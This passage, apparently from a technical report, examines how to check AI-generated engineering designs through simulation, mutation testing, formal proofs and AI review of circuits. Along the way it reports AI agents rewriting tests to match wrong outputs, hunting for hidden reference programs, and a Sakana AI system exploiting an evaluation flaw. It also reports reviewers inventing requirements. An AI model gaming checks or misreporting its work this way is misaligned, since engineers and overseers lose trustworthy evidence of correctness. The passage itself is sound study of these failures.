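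For the best eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, the simulation ran to the end in 90.1% of tests, but only 73.0% of tests passed every comparison. The researchers attribute the 17.1-point difference to physical or geometrical errors that are hard to detect. That figure may be slightly too high, because passing every comparison also required choosing the right software components at the start. The computed motion matched the experts' in 77.5% of tests, 12.6 points below the share that ran to the end. For the two proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, the difference between running to the end and passing every comparison was smaller, at 10.6 points.

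A harder set of tasks included a table whose top had its centre at height zero. To stand the table on the floor, language models had to raise it by the height of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many raised it by the height of the legs alone. If the legs are 700 mm long and the top is 40 mm thick, this mistake leaves the feet 20 mm below the floor. An error message pointing this out would have been more useful than a simulation of the table.

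An engineer with a new design has no expert simulation to compare it with, and expert simulations contain mistakes too. Gerstmayr and colleagues report that the best proprietary model exposed roughly as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference simulations as it made itself. They suggest comparing several independently generated simulations, possibly in different programs.

When several programs are used to check a design, the independence of the checks matters more than the number of programs. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares the same building frame for three analysis programs. In ten trials on each of 20 frames, all 200 scripts for one program were correct. The other two programs had a few failures, which the researchers attribute mostly to differences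 in syntax. Comparing the three results could expose these failures. But the system first converts the description into one shared file, then translates that file for each program. If it records a 2 m beam as 1 m in the shared file, all three programs will give the same wrong answer.

### The sinking of Sleipner A

People made errors of this kind long before AI systems did. Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a concrete base made of tall hollow cells. In August 1991, workers were letting water into the floating base to lower it in a fjord near Stavanger, so that the deck could be fitted. At a depth of about 65 metres, a wall cracked and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and broke apart on the seabed. Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million.

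The engineers had used finite element analysis to calculate the stresses in the walls. Between the round cells were small three-sided spaces open to the sea, where the water pressed hard on the concrete. The model divided this region into pieces that were too large and badly shaped, and it underestimated the shear stress, which tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, by 47%. The walls were therefore too weak, and some of the steel reinforcement was too short. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres.

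This was an error in the model, and it spread to everything that relied on the model. Comparing the calculated stress with the wall's strength could not reveal it, because the calculated stress was wrong. Testing the solver on standard beams would not have helped either, since a solver can be accurate for a beam and still give a poor answer for a complicated corner divided too coarsely.

Engineers can guard against a coarse model by dividing it into smaller and smaller pieces, rerunning it each time, until the answer stops changing. They can also estimate the shear force in a wall by hand from the water pressure and the wall's width. This takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the result doesn't depend on how they divided the model. Neither method would reveal a wrong load or length. To find those errors, somebody has to compare the model with the specification or with measurements of the real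 structure.

### When the generator optimises against the check

Many AI systems check a design while producing it, rather than only after it is finished. They use the result to change the design, then run the check again. This produces better designs, but it makes passing the final check weaker evidence that the design is sound than it seems.

Suppose that a bracket must stay below 250 megapascals and that every draft would really reach 260. The simulation is right on average, but its error varies from draft to draft, with a standard deviation of 5%, or 13 megapascals. A single draft has about a 22% chance of passing by luck. If a generator tries ten different drafts whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

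1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92%

The company then keeps the draft that passed. The simulation is as accurate as before, but the generator's repeated attempts amount to a search for a draft that the simulation wrongly passes. Real drafts often resemble one another, so the simulation's errors on them are partly related, and ten attempts will produce fewer false passes than if the errors were independent. A generator that learns where the simulation is too optimistic can do more damage, because it no longer depends on chance to produce a false pass.

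The structural-design system of Luo and colleagues works in such a loop. When a design breaks a rule, the software reports to the language model which limit was broken and by how much, and the model tries again, up to ten times. The share of designs that passed rose from 56.8% to 98.6%. The designs that still failed were all frames with a fault in the arrangement of beams and columns, which the loop could not change. The software reported them as failures, as a checker should. But the same checks guided the designs and produced the score, so 98.6% measures how often the loop satisfies its own checks, not how often an independent engineer would accept the structure. The researchers leave a blind comparison with registered engineers to future work.

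The loop also removed spare strength. The designs used about 5.8% less material, and the average of their lowest safety factors, roughly how many times stronger or stiffer each design is than the rules require, fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. That average is still generous, and saving material is a legitimate aim, but spare strength also protects against errors that the simulation doesn't model. Reading the cantilever as half its true length made it seem to use only a quarter as much of its limit as it really did. A beam trimmed until it appeared to use 64% of its limit did not survive that mistake, but one that appeared to use 20% would have.

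A feedback loop can also change the share of flawed designs that a checker misses. In the study by Zou and colleagues, the expert's sample contained 150 schematics that the checker had passed and 150 that it had rejected. About 6.7% of the passed schematics and 97.3% of the rejected ones were flawed. With feedback from the checker, GPT-5.4 produced a passing schematic in 94% of its runs on one set of tasks. If the same percentages held there, 100 runs would give about 6.3 flawed schematics among the 94 that passed and 5.8 among the 6 that failed. The checker would miss about half of all the flawed schematics, compared with 6.4% in the expert's sample.

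The checker is no worse than before in this calculation, but GPT-5.4 has corrected most of the flaws the checker can report, so those that remain are mainly ones it can't. The share of passed schematics that are flawed stays at 6.7%, and there is no reason to expect more rounds with the same checker to lower it.

Such a search can produce strange results. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. A program generated settings for a reconfigurable chip called an FPGA, scored each circuit on how well it separated the tones, and combined and altered the best ones. After thousands of rounds, it had a working circuit that used fewer than 40 of the 100 available cells and no clock. Some of those cells had no connection that should have let them affect the output, yet the circuit worked less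 well when Thompson disabled them.

Thompson tested each circuit on a real chip rather than in a simulation. The search produced a circuit that used physical effects in that chip that an ordinary logic simulator leaves out. The circuit worked less well on another part of the same chip and at temperatures far from the original test temperatures. Even a physical test can therefore be too narrow if the generator has tried thousands of designs on one sample under one set of conditions.

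More recently, in February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics processors and reported that some of it ran many times faster than the standard versions. Outside users soon found that at least one of these programs was slower. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a weakness in the evaluation code that let some programs skip the check for correct answers. The system wrote software, but an AI that designs physical parts such as brackets could exploit a mistake in a stress simulation in the same way, without anyone intending it.

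The remedy is to keep at least one check out of the loop, as the stent study did with its separate simulation. Anand and colleagues kept a second set of labelled buildings away from their agents for the same reason. However, one formula in their paper selects the version of each program that best matches the experts on that second set, while their pseudocode takes the last version. If they followed the formula, their scores are somewhat too high.

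A separate check also becomes less useful with repeated use. If it rejects a bracket and the engineer passes the reason back to the generator, the next draft will suit that check as well. After a few rounds, the check has helped shape the design, so the engineer needs a new one, such as loading a real bracket until it breaks.

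## Testing the tests and proving properties

When an AI agent writes both a design and its tests, the tests can pass even if the design is wrong. For example, if the agent reads a load specified in kilonewtons as newtons, the load in its program will be 1,000 times too small. The tests will still pass because the agent will use the same wrong load to work out the expected answers. Engineers can get stronger evidence by putting known faults into a design and checking whether the tests detect them. For some designs, mainly digital circuits, they can also prove that a particular failure is impossible.

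### Wrong programs that passed their own tests

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied how AI systems write and test finite element programs. They gave 15 language models five attempts at each of 17 tasks, such as computing how a thin plate bends or how a solid block moves under a sudden load. A program counted as correct only if it matched a hidden reference program on every set of inputs in the evaluation.

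When the models had to answer without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, in 87.1% of attempts. The researchers also asked each model to write tests, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected the faulty programs they had prepared for it. Only 49.9% of Claude Fable 5.1's tests succeeded, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs in only 54.1% of attempts but came third at writing tests, with 74.3%. A model's skill at writing programs is therefore a poor guide to its skill at testing them. The test score doesn't separate missed flaws from false alarms, since either mistake makes a test fail.

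Six of the models then worked as agents that could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. The researchers used two set-ups, a simple one of their own and a general coding framework called OpenHands. In early runs, some agents tried to find the reference programs on the computer, so the researchers isolated later runs. The agents submitted 926 programs in 1,020 runs. Of these programs, 249 (27%) were wrong, and the agents had done some checking on all 249.

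| What was wrong with the agent's checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| They covered only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric, which many wrong programs also achieve |
| They shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
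| The agent changed a test or explained away its result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the program after its last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula, and the program then gave an impossible negative value |
| They accepted almost any number | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so zero would have passed |

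The shares add up to more than 100% because one program could have several problems. They are also approximate. Three AI models sorted the cases independently and agreed completely on only 104, so a fourth model decided the other 145. The study did not sort the checks behind the 677 correct programs. Many of those checks may have had equally poor coverage, in which case poor coverage would not explain why these particular programs were wrong.

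An agent that tested only a cube could have found its mistake by testing more shapes. More tests would not have helped Kimi K3, because it would have calculated every new expected answer with the same misread parameter. The expected answer has to come from elsewhere, such as a textbook solution, a measurement or a person who has read the specification independently.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

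Hamdi and colleagues report two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass³ is the chance that all three are. If c of five attempts at a task were correct, the estimates are

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n. Suppose that three of the five were correct. There are ten ways to choose three attempts. Every choice includes at least one correct program, because only two were wrong, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one choice consists entirely of correct programs, so Pass³ is 10%.

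Claude Opus 5, working in the researchers' simple set-up, reached a Pass@3 of 96.5% and a Pass³ of 77.1%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, being able to run code raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6% but left Pass³ at about 38%. A high Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is correct. The researchers could tell because they had reference programs, but an engineer with a new problem usually can't.

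The researchers also tried having GPT-6 Astra write the programs and a different model, Claude Fable 5.1, test them. The tester had the specification and could run a compiled copy of the program, but it did not have the source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next, sent written criticism to GPT-6 Astra and alone decided when to submit. This pair reached a Pass@3 of 97.6% and a Pass³ of 88.8%, the highest scores in the study.

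In one run with the roles reversed, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for a rubber-like material. Its first version matched a textbook solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra then tried other loads and shapes, and several tests failed. One test moved the whole boundary of the piece by the same distance, so the inside should have moved by that distance too, but it moved by the wrong amount. Claude Fable 5.1 traced this to an incorrect derivative, and its third version passed both GPT-6 Astra's 27 checks and the independent evaluation.

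The results are promising, but they do not show that separating the roles caused the improvement. The study did not test either model working alone as an agent, so the only comparison is with programs the models wrote without running any code. Those programs had Pass³ scores of 68.8% and 79.4%. Some of the gain may come from running the code or using more computing power. Hamdi and colleagues say a fair comparison would give both arrangements the same computing budget.

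The study also doesn't show how to choose a tester. GPT-6 Astra was much better at writing tests in the earlier exercise, but the pair produced 10 wrong programs out of 85 when Astra was the tester and 6 when the roles were reversed. A difference that small could be due to chance. In both arrangements, the tester had approved all the wrong programs.

### Negative controls and mutants

An engineer can find out how good a set of tests is by running them on designs that are known to be wrong. Suppose that two parts of a chip, A and B, share one memory. Each part sends a request when it needs the memory, and a small circuit, the arbiter, grants access. It must never grant both requests at once. In the simplest version, A always goes first:

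grant A = request A

grant B = request B and not request A

An AI agent writes two tests for the arbiter, one in which only A requests the memory and one in which only B does. In each test, the arbiter should grant the request. It passes both.

The engineer starts with a *negative control*, a case that the tests must reject. They replace the arbiter with one that always grants both requests and run the tests again. Both tests should fail. If the test for A still passes, it probably checks only A's grant.

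Next, the engineer makes a mutant by deleting "and not request A" from the second line, so B gets the memory whenever it requests it. The mutant still behaves correctly when only A or only B sends a request, so it passes both tests, but it grants both requests when they arrive together. Engineers say that this mutant has "survived", which shows that the tests are missing a case where A and B send requests together. The engineer adds that test. The original arbiter passes it and the mutant fails, so the tests have now "killed" the mutant.

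Some mutants survive because they behave the same as the original design. For example, if the engineer changes the first line to "request A and (request A or request B)", the arbiter gives the same results as before, so no test can detect the change. Engineers call such mutants equivalent and leave them out of the count. The share of the remaining mutants that survive is the tests' missed-flaw rate for that kind of fault.

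### Tests for a cryptographic chip

In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to a much larger design. AI agents moved a circuit for quantum-resistant encryption and digital signatures to a new FPGA card. The card gave exactly the right output for all six of its operations. Its interface could accept only 85 of the 285 official test cases, and the card passed all 85.

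The agents' process required a negative control and mutants for each automatic check. By the end, the checks on the software that drives the card killed all 402 of their mutants. This result was guaranteed, because the agents had written the mutants themselves and had to rework each check until it killed them all.

For a fairer measure, the researchers used a program that changes one random bit in a module's netlist, the list of its logic gates and the connections between them. They made 399 mutants of three modules, and the existing tests detected 303. Of the 96 mutants that passed, the researchers proved that 19 were equivalent to the original modules and 22 were not. They could not determine whether the other 55 were equivalent.

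| Which mutants count | Number | Killed | Kill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 399 | 303 | 76% |
| All except the 19 equivalent ones, if the 55 are real faults | 380 | 303 | 80% |
| All except the 19 and the 55, if the 55 are equivalent too | 325 | 303 | 93% |

The tests therefore missed between 7% and 20% of the mutants that changed the circuit's behaviour. They detected 92% of all mutants in a module that does the central arithmetic, but only 53% in the one that recovers a shared key from an encrypted message. No test in the experiment gave the second module a corrupted message, for which the standard requires a random-looking answer.

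An AI agent studied the surviving mutants and wrote five new tests in less than two hours. The researchers then made 150 fresh mutants. The new tests raised the kill rate from 48% to 74% for the key-recovery module and from 76% to 82% for the signature-verification module, but did not change it for the arithmetic module. The original design passed all the new tests, so the earlier survivors had revealed gaps in the tests rather than errors in the circuit.

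Random one-bit changes do not represent every mistake. If a designer forgets to write a safety check, there is no gate to alter. The agents' starting circuit had flaws of this kind, and testing with mutants did not reveal them.

### AI reviewers on the same design

That circuit had four known flaws, none of which appeared when the inputs were valid. The signature verifier lacked two checks, so it could accept certain malformed signatures. The other two flaws were in the part that protects secret keys, and a hostile host computer could use either one to recover a stored key. In one, the random-number generator and the unit that encrypts keys for storage could use the same calculating unit, a hash core, at the same time. In the other, the host could choose a number that the encryption relies on being different each time.

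AI agents had found all four flaws while moving the design, but only after 7 to 13 weeks. To measure how reliably agents could find them, Park and colleagues gave the original code to new sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 that had no record of the earlier work. In 54 sessions, the prompt named the part to examine, either the key storage or the verifier, and each of these sessions found both known flaws in its part.

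Finding the flaws was harder when reviewers had the whole design. Six sessions were simply asked to review it, and all six found both key-storage flaws, but only three found one of the verifier flaws and only one found the other. Six more sessions had a prompt that stated what the design was meant to do. All of them found both verifier flaws, but those statements pointed towards the flawed parts. The results are a good reason to review one module at a time, although the researchers already knew which modules to name.

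Because this model had found the flaws before, the researchers planted eight new ones, each a random change to a single line. They kept a change only if the functional tests missed it and a security check caught it. Although the prompts named the part containing the flaw, reviewers found the planted key-storage flaws in only 3 of 20 sessions, compared with all 20 for the planted verifier flaws.

Reviewers also examined clean code in 24 sessions and raised false alarms in three, all among the 12 sessions on the key-storage part. They described a real weakness in the code they had, but a circuit outside that code made it harmless. Reviewing one module at a time makes such false alarms possible. Reviewers found the planted flaw in 3 of the 20 sessions on flawed key-storage code, so an alarm on that part was very weak evidence of a planted flaw. With only four planted flaws in each part and one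 AI model, these results can't give a general error rate for AI review.

### Proving that two grants never happen together

The simple arbiter has only four combinations of requests, so an engineer can try them all. Larger circuits can have too many combinations to try. A 64-bit multiplier takes two 64-bit numbers, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers each testing a billion pairs a second would need nearly 11 trillion years to try them all. Testing a few million pairs at random may reveal common faults, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that affects only one pair.

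Formal verification replaces the trials with an argument that covers every input. Take a fairer arbiter with one bit of memory that records whose turn it is:

grant A = request A and (not request B or it is A's turn)

grant B = request B and (not request A or it is B's turn)

If both grants were on, both requests would have to be on too. The first line would then require it to be A's turn, and the second would require it to be B's. A single bit can't record both, so the two grants can never be on together, whatever the requests and however long the chip has been running.

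A proof tool does this automatically. It translates the circuit and the property into logic and searches for any combination of inputs and memory that breaks the property. If the engineer cuts the second line down to "grant B = request B", the tool reports a counterexample in which both parts send requests and it is A's turn. An agent can use the counterexample to correct the circuit.

A circuit with more memory may need a further step. Suppose the designer stores "A's turn" and "B's turn" in two separate bits. If both were ever on, the arbiter could grant both requests. The tool has to prove that exactly one bit is on when the chip starts, and that if exactly one is on at one clock tick, exactly one is on at the next. By induction, exactly one is on at every tick.

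A tool can also limit its search to a fixed number of ticks. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (Tran, 2026) stresses that this bounded search can find a fault but can't rule out one that appears later. An engineer who reads "no errors" in a report needs to know which of these checks the tool ran.

Proof becomes difficult as designs grow. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so 100 bits allow more than 10³⁰. Proof tools can often avoid examining states one by one, but not always, and multipliers are notoriously hard for them. Engineers commonly divide a design into parts and prove each part separately. In 2023, one team reported using this approach to prove in 7.5 hours that a unit for dividing high-precision numbers was correct. Simulation remains the main method for larger designs, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*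 (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026).

As with the arbiter, two units must never hold the cryptographic design's shared hash core at once. Park and colleagues had a proof tool check the original circuit. It found a case in which the random-number generator and the key-encryption unit both held the core by the third tick after a reset. A simulation of the full core confirmed the fault. The tool proved that this can never happen in the corrected circuit. The researchers then deleted one condition from the circuit as a negative control, and the proof failed as expected.

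The formal checks also caught all four planted key-storage flaws, including two that the AI reviewers had missed in every session. This perfect score was guaranteed, because the researchers had discarded any key-storage flaw that a formal check did not catch. Catching two of the four also depended on a formal check that the researchers had written for this experiment. The comparison still shows that a proof tool can catch small faults that an AI reviewer misses, if someone has already stated the right property.

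### What a proof can leave out

An arbiter that never grants any request would pass a proof that it never grants two at once, but it would be useless. The engineer needs a second property, such as that a part that keeps requesting the memory gets it within ten ticks. A proof tool checks only the properties it is given, so it will report success even if nobody thought of the second one.

A property can also be true only because the situations it covers never occur. For example, the rule "if the chip is in test mode, A never gets the memory" holds if a wiring mistake prevents the chip from ever entering test mode. The same can happen when engineers tell the tool which inputs to expect. If they specify that A always requests the memory and that A and B never request it together, but the circuit requires B to request it first, then no allowed case remains, and the tool can "prove" any property.

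Tran found that an open-source tool silently dropped properties stored in a separate file, then reported a pass for a circuit with a known fault. When Tran put the same properties directly into the circuit's code, the tool found the fault. A negative control, which is a circuit that ought to fail, exposes this problem immediately by passing. Engineers can also use the tool to generate an example in which a property's condition occurs. If it can't produce one, they should find out why.

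The model may be simpler than the circuit, and sometimes this is safe. Park and colleagues left out the units that do the cryptographic calculations and allowed their outputs to take any value. The real units can produce only some of those values, so a proof that covers every value also covers the real circuit. If the researchers had instead assumed that a unit always finishes within 20 ticks, the proof would not apply to a circuit in which it sometimes took 21.

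Ordinary logic models also leave out physics. They treat each signal as 0 or 1, whereas a real wire has a voltage that takes time to change. The proof about the hash core shows that two units never hold it at the same time, but it does not rule out leaks of secrets. Somebody might recover a key by measuring the chip's power use or disturbing its supply voltage, and Park and colleagues excluded both attacks from their study.

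### Can AI write the properties?

If a language model could turn a specification into a good set of properties, engineers could use proof far more often. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 83 open-source circuit designs, including processors, memory controllers and encryption units. Each model received only a written specification. The researchers kept the properties that a tool could prove for the correct version of each circuit, then counted how many of the circuit's 20 mutants violated at least one of them.

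GPT-5.2 produced valid syntax 95% of the time, and the tool proved about 22 of its 30 properties for each design, but those properties caught only 10.2% of the mutants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result in a single run, at 11.7%, or between two and three of the 20 mutants. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when the properties from three runs were combined, at 18.5%. Most of the properties were true but shallow. For example, a property might state that two signals are never on together when the fault was in how the circuit calculated them.

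Stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages probably understate what AI can do now. But a valid and proven property may still catch very little, whichever model writes it. A company can measure this for its own designs with the same method, by counting how many mutants break the properties.

Wu and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a faulty circuit along with the specification. This helped the model write properties that exposed the faults in some designs, but it made the results worse on some larger ones. The researchers suggest that the model had followed the faulty circuit instead of the specification. This is the same danger as in the finite element study, where the program and its tests shared an error.

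Sometimes the specification and the circuit contradict each other. Tran asked GPT-4o, a much older model, to write properties for an arbiter that was supposed to take turns, but the code that came with the specification declared a circuit with no memory. A circuit can't take turns without storing who went last, so no such circuit could satisfy the sensible properties GPT-4o wrote about turns. In every run, the agents failed to repair the circuit, though a person could have resolved the contradiction with one decision.

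*Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) describes a system designed for cases like this. It uses failed proofs to revise the specification and the properties as well as the circuit. Revising a property is sensible when the property is wrong, but the system could also easily pass by weakening a correct property until the faulty circuit satisfies it. Agents in the finite element study similarly changed their tests to fit wrong answers. An engineer should therefore review every change to a property, even if nobody reviews every change to the code.

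### The argument over "guaranteed safe" design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should have to show that their systems are safe, and that tests alone can't show this. In its proposed approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in that model.

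They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Relying on tests also means assuming that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. In their engineering example, about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better. This supports using theory as well as trials, but it is weaker support for formal proof, since bridge engineers also relied on material tests, inspections and generous safety margins.

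Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a proof tool could use, and nobody can fully measure the starting state of a real situation. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one group of proposals would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but he doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, calls his talk one of the two most substantive critiques.

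The two sides disagree less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof that nothing can go wrong or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, and they want the world model to err on the side of including too many possible effects. They acknowledge that it is hard to write a specification that matches what people intend. Their critics do not deny that proof works for software and circuits.

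For engineering designs, the disagreement is about how much of the world the property depends on. The arbiter's property depends only on two requests and one bit of memory, and the designer knows every value they can take. An engineer can also use the stress formula to prove that the stress in the steel arm described earlier stays below 250 megapascals for every load under 600 newtons. But that proof depends on the steel being as strong as its certificate states and on the formula describing the real arm. Somebody could also hang an 80-kilogram pump on the arm, which would load it with more than 600 newtons.

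## AI review of circuits and hardware code

A proof tool checks only the properties somebody has written for it. An AI reviewer needs less preparation because it can read a specification in ordinary English alongside the design. It can then give an opinion within seconds. Hardware code suits AI review well because the whole design is text. Software can also export a circuit board's schematic as a text list of parts and the connections between them.

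### Twelve AI reviewers and no simulator

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers misjudge short Verilog modules. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of modules. The modules in each pair share a specification, but one passes its simulation tests and the other fails them. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of code-writing models, made the mistakes in 97 of the failing modules, and engineers inserted the faults in the other 17 by hand.

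Twelve language models each received the specification and one module at a time. For each module, they had to answer "correct" or "buggy", or abstain, and give a short reason. They couldn't run any code. The table shows five of the models.

| AI reviewer | Missed-flaw rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 93.4% |
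| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 66.2% |

Eleven of the twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the flawed modules, while false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Altogether, the reviewers rejected sound modules 325 times and passed flawed ones 59 times. GPT-4.1's low missed-flaw rate is weak evidence that it can detect flaws, since it also rejected most of the sound modules.

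Half the modules in the benchmark are flawed, probably a higher share than an engineer would usually see. If only 10 of 100 modules were flawed and the models' error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would flag nearly all 10, along with 26 sound ones, so only about 27% of its alarms would be real. An engineer who has to dismiss nearly three false alarms for each real one may well stop reading the alarms carefully. In the same case, about 86% of Claude Haiku 5.5's alarms would be real.

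The modules are also very small, at 6 to 134 lines, and the longer ones drew the most false alarms. Most of the specifications and correct modules come from a public benchmark, so some models may have seen the answers in training. Mahmud did not test the strongest models available in November 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which might do better, but a stronger generator than Qwen2.5-Coder would probably make subtler mistakes.

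### Why reviewers reject sound code

Some false alarms came from misapplied Verilog rules. In one module, a multiplier shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in an 8-bit wire. Verilog widens the number to eight bits before shifting it, so no bits are lost, but Gemini 3.8 Flash objected that the top bits would be lost, with a stated confidence of 98%.

Reviewers also invented requirements. Some rejected modules for responding a clock tick too late or resetting in the wrong way, though the specification had no rule about either. Others objected to legal features of SystemVerilog, a newer version of Verilog.

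The models' stated confidence was often no help in judging whether their answers were correct. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules, although it was wrong about 48. Every model could abstain, but none did in the main test. Models that reasoned at length before answering gave more realistic confidence figures.

### When the answer key is wrong

The benchmark uses simulation tests to decide which modules are flawed, and the tests were sometimes wrong. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and examined the modules that had failed only a few comparisons. In six pairs, the supposedly flawed module had sound logic. Three of these modules contained an explicit delay, which made the simulated output arrive too late for the test's very fast clock. The other three disagreed with the reference only at the start of the simulation. One of these three copied its input to its output, and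 all 12 reviewers had correctly called it sound.

These six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent missed flaws. Removing them lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's missed-flaw rate from 8.3% to 3.5%. They had also made it look as if most reviewers missed 30–50% of the mistakes made by a specially trained version of the generator. All of those apparent misses came from the three modules with delays.

At least one error in the other direction remains. All 12 reviewers rejected a module that is marked correct in the answer key. The module gives the wrong output for one entry in its specification's table of required outputs, and its own tests do not catch this. The reviewers were arguably right, and this module accounts for one of Claude Haiku 5.5's two false alarms.

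*RTL-BenchMT* (2026) finds that about 10% of the test cases in each of several hardware-code benchmarks are ambiguous. A company that tests an AI reviewer on its old designs should therefore recheck any design where several reviewers reject the recorded answer.

### Real mistakes are harder to find than planted ones

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant, a copy of the correct module with a single operation changed. The 12 reviewers missed the real mistake in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) but missed the mutant in only 9 of 504 (1.8%). Their false-alarm rate hardly changed, as expected, because the correct modules were the same in both comparisons.

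Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas a language model's mistake sits in code generated to look right. If so, a company that tests its reviewer only on mutants will find that it misses about three times as many flaws as expected. Planted faults can also be hard to find, as some in the cryptographic chip were.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so if the answer form puts the verdict first, a model without hidden reasoning has to give its verdict before working through the design. Gemma 4, for example, reviewed a module that should output 1 when its two inputs match. It answered "correct", then worked through the logic and concluded that the module did the opposite. Fifteen answers contradicted themselves in this way. When the form asked for the reason first, the models got all 15 right.

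Mahmud tested two changes separately on the three models that had gained most from the combination. One change put the reason before the verdict on the form, and the other told the models to trace the signals step by step. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. The tracing instruction alone made the answers three times as long and lowered accuracy by about a point. Both changes together raised accuracy by 13 points.

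However, two of the three models then missed more flaws. The table gives the number of errors on the 114 sound and 114 flawed modules, with the original form and with both changes.

| AI reviewer | False alarms, original | False alarms, changed | Missed flaws, original | Missed flaws, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61 | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 18 | 4 | 4 |

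With the changes, GPT-4.1 mini raised 40 fewer false alarms but missed 13 more flaws. That trade-off is worthwhile if every module then goes through thorough simulation, but not if the AI review is the last check before manufacture. Results changed little for models that already reasoned at length. With the new form, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 98.2% of modules correctly, the best result for a single model, and missed no flaws.

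### A correct verdict for the wrong reason

An AI reviewer can reject a flawed module without finding what is wrong with it. One specification required every change to happen on the rising edge of the clock, but the module could reset at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module because of a legal construct, and neither mentioned the reset. An engineer who looked into their complaint would find it baseless and might then pass the module.

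To see how often reviewers reject a flawed module for the wrong reason, Mahmud had two of the 12 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the reasons given for all 1,309 correct rejections. A third model settled their disagreements, and a person checked every reason the models had labelled false. In about 94% of the rejections, the reviewer had identified the real flaw. If a rejection counts only when its reason is right, the missed-flaw rate across all 12 reviewers rises from 4.3% to 9.8%. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the flawed modules but gave the right reason for only 41%.

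Each AI judge gave higher marks to reasons written by models from its own company, by up to 9 points. So it is safer to have a model from another company check a reviewer's reasons, and safer still to have an engineer check them.

### DRCY, an AI reviewer for circuit boards

Some companies already use AI reviewers on schematics. Dumont and colleagues describe how DRCY, the review tool that AllSpice sells, reviews a schematic. Software first turns each page into a list of components, pins and connections. An AI agent then sorts the components into groups that work together, such as a voltage regulator with its feedback resistors and capacitors. The tool uses these groups because a whole page could contain more text than a model can handle at once, and the researchers think it would also make the model's review less focused.

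DRCY next looks for each component's datasheet in the customer's library or a distributor's. One agent picks out the pages with pin descriptions, electrical limits and example circuits. A second condenses them, and a third scores the summary out of ten, with pin coverage making up 40% of the score. If the score is too low, DRCY tries other sources, up to five attempts in all. The score measures how complete the summary is, so a summary of the datasheet for the wrong version of a component could still score well.

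Several copies of a review agent then examine each group at the same time. Each copy has the connections, the datasheet summaries and a checklist, and gives a verdict on the pins. In AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews*, for example, DRCY examined a regulator labelled 1.8 volts. It read the reference voltage from the datasheet, calculated the output from the two resistors and found that it would not be 1.8 volts, a fault that an electrical rule check would have missed. It then suggested another resistor.

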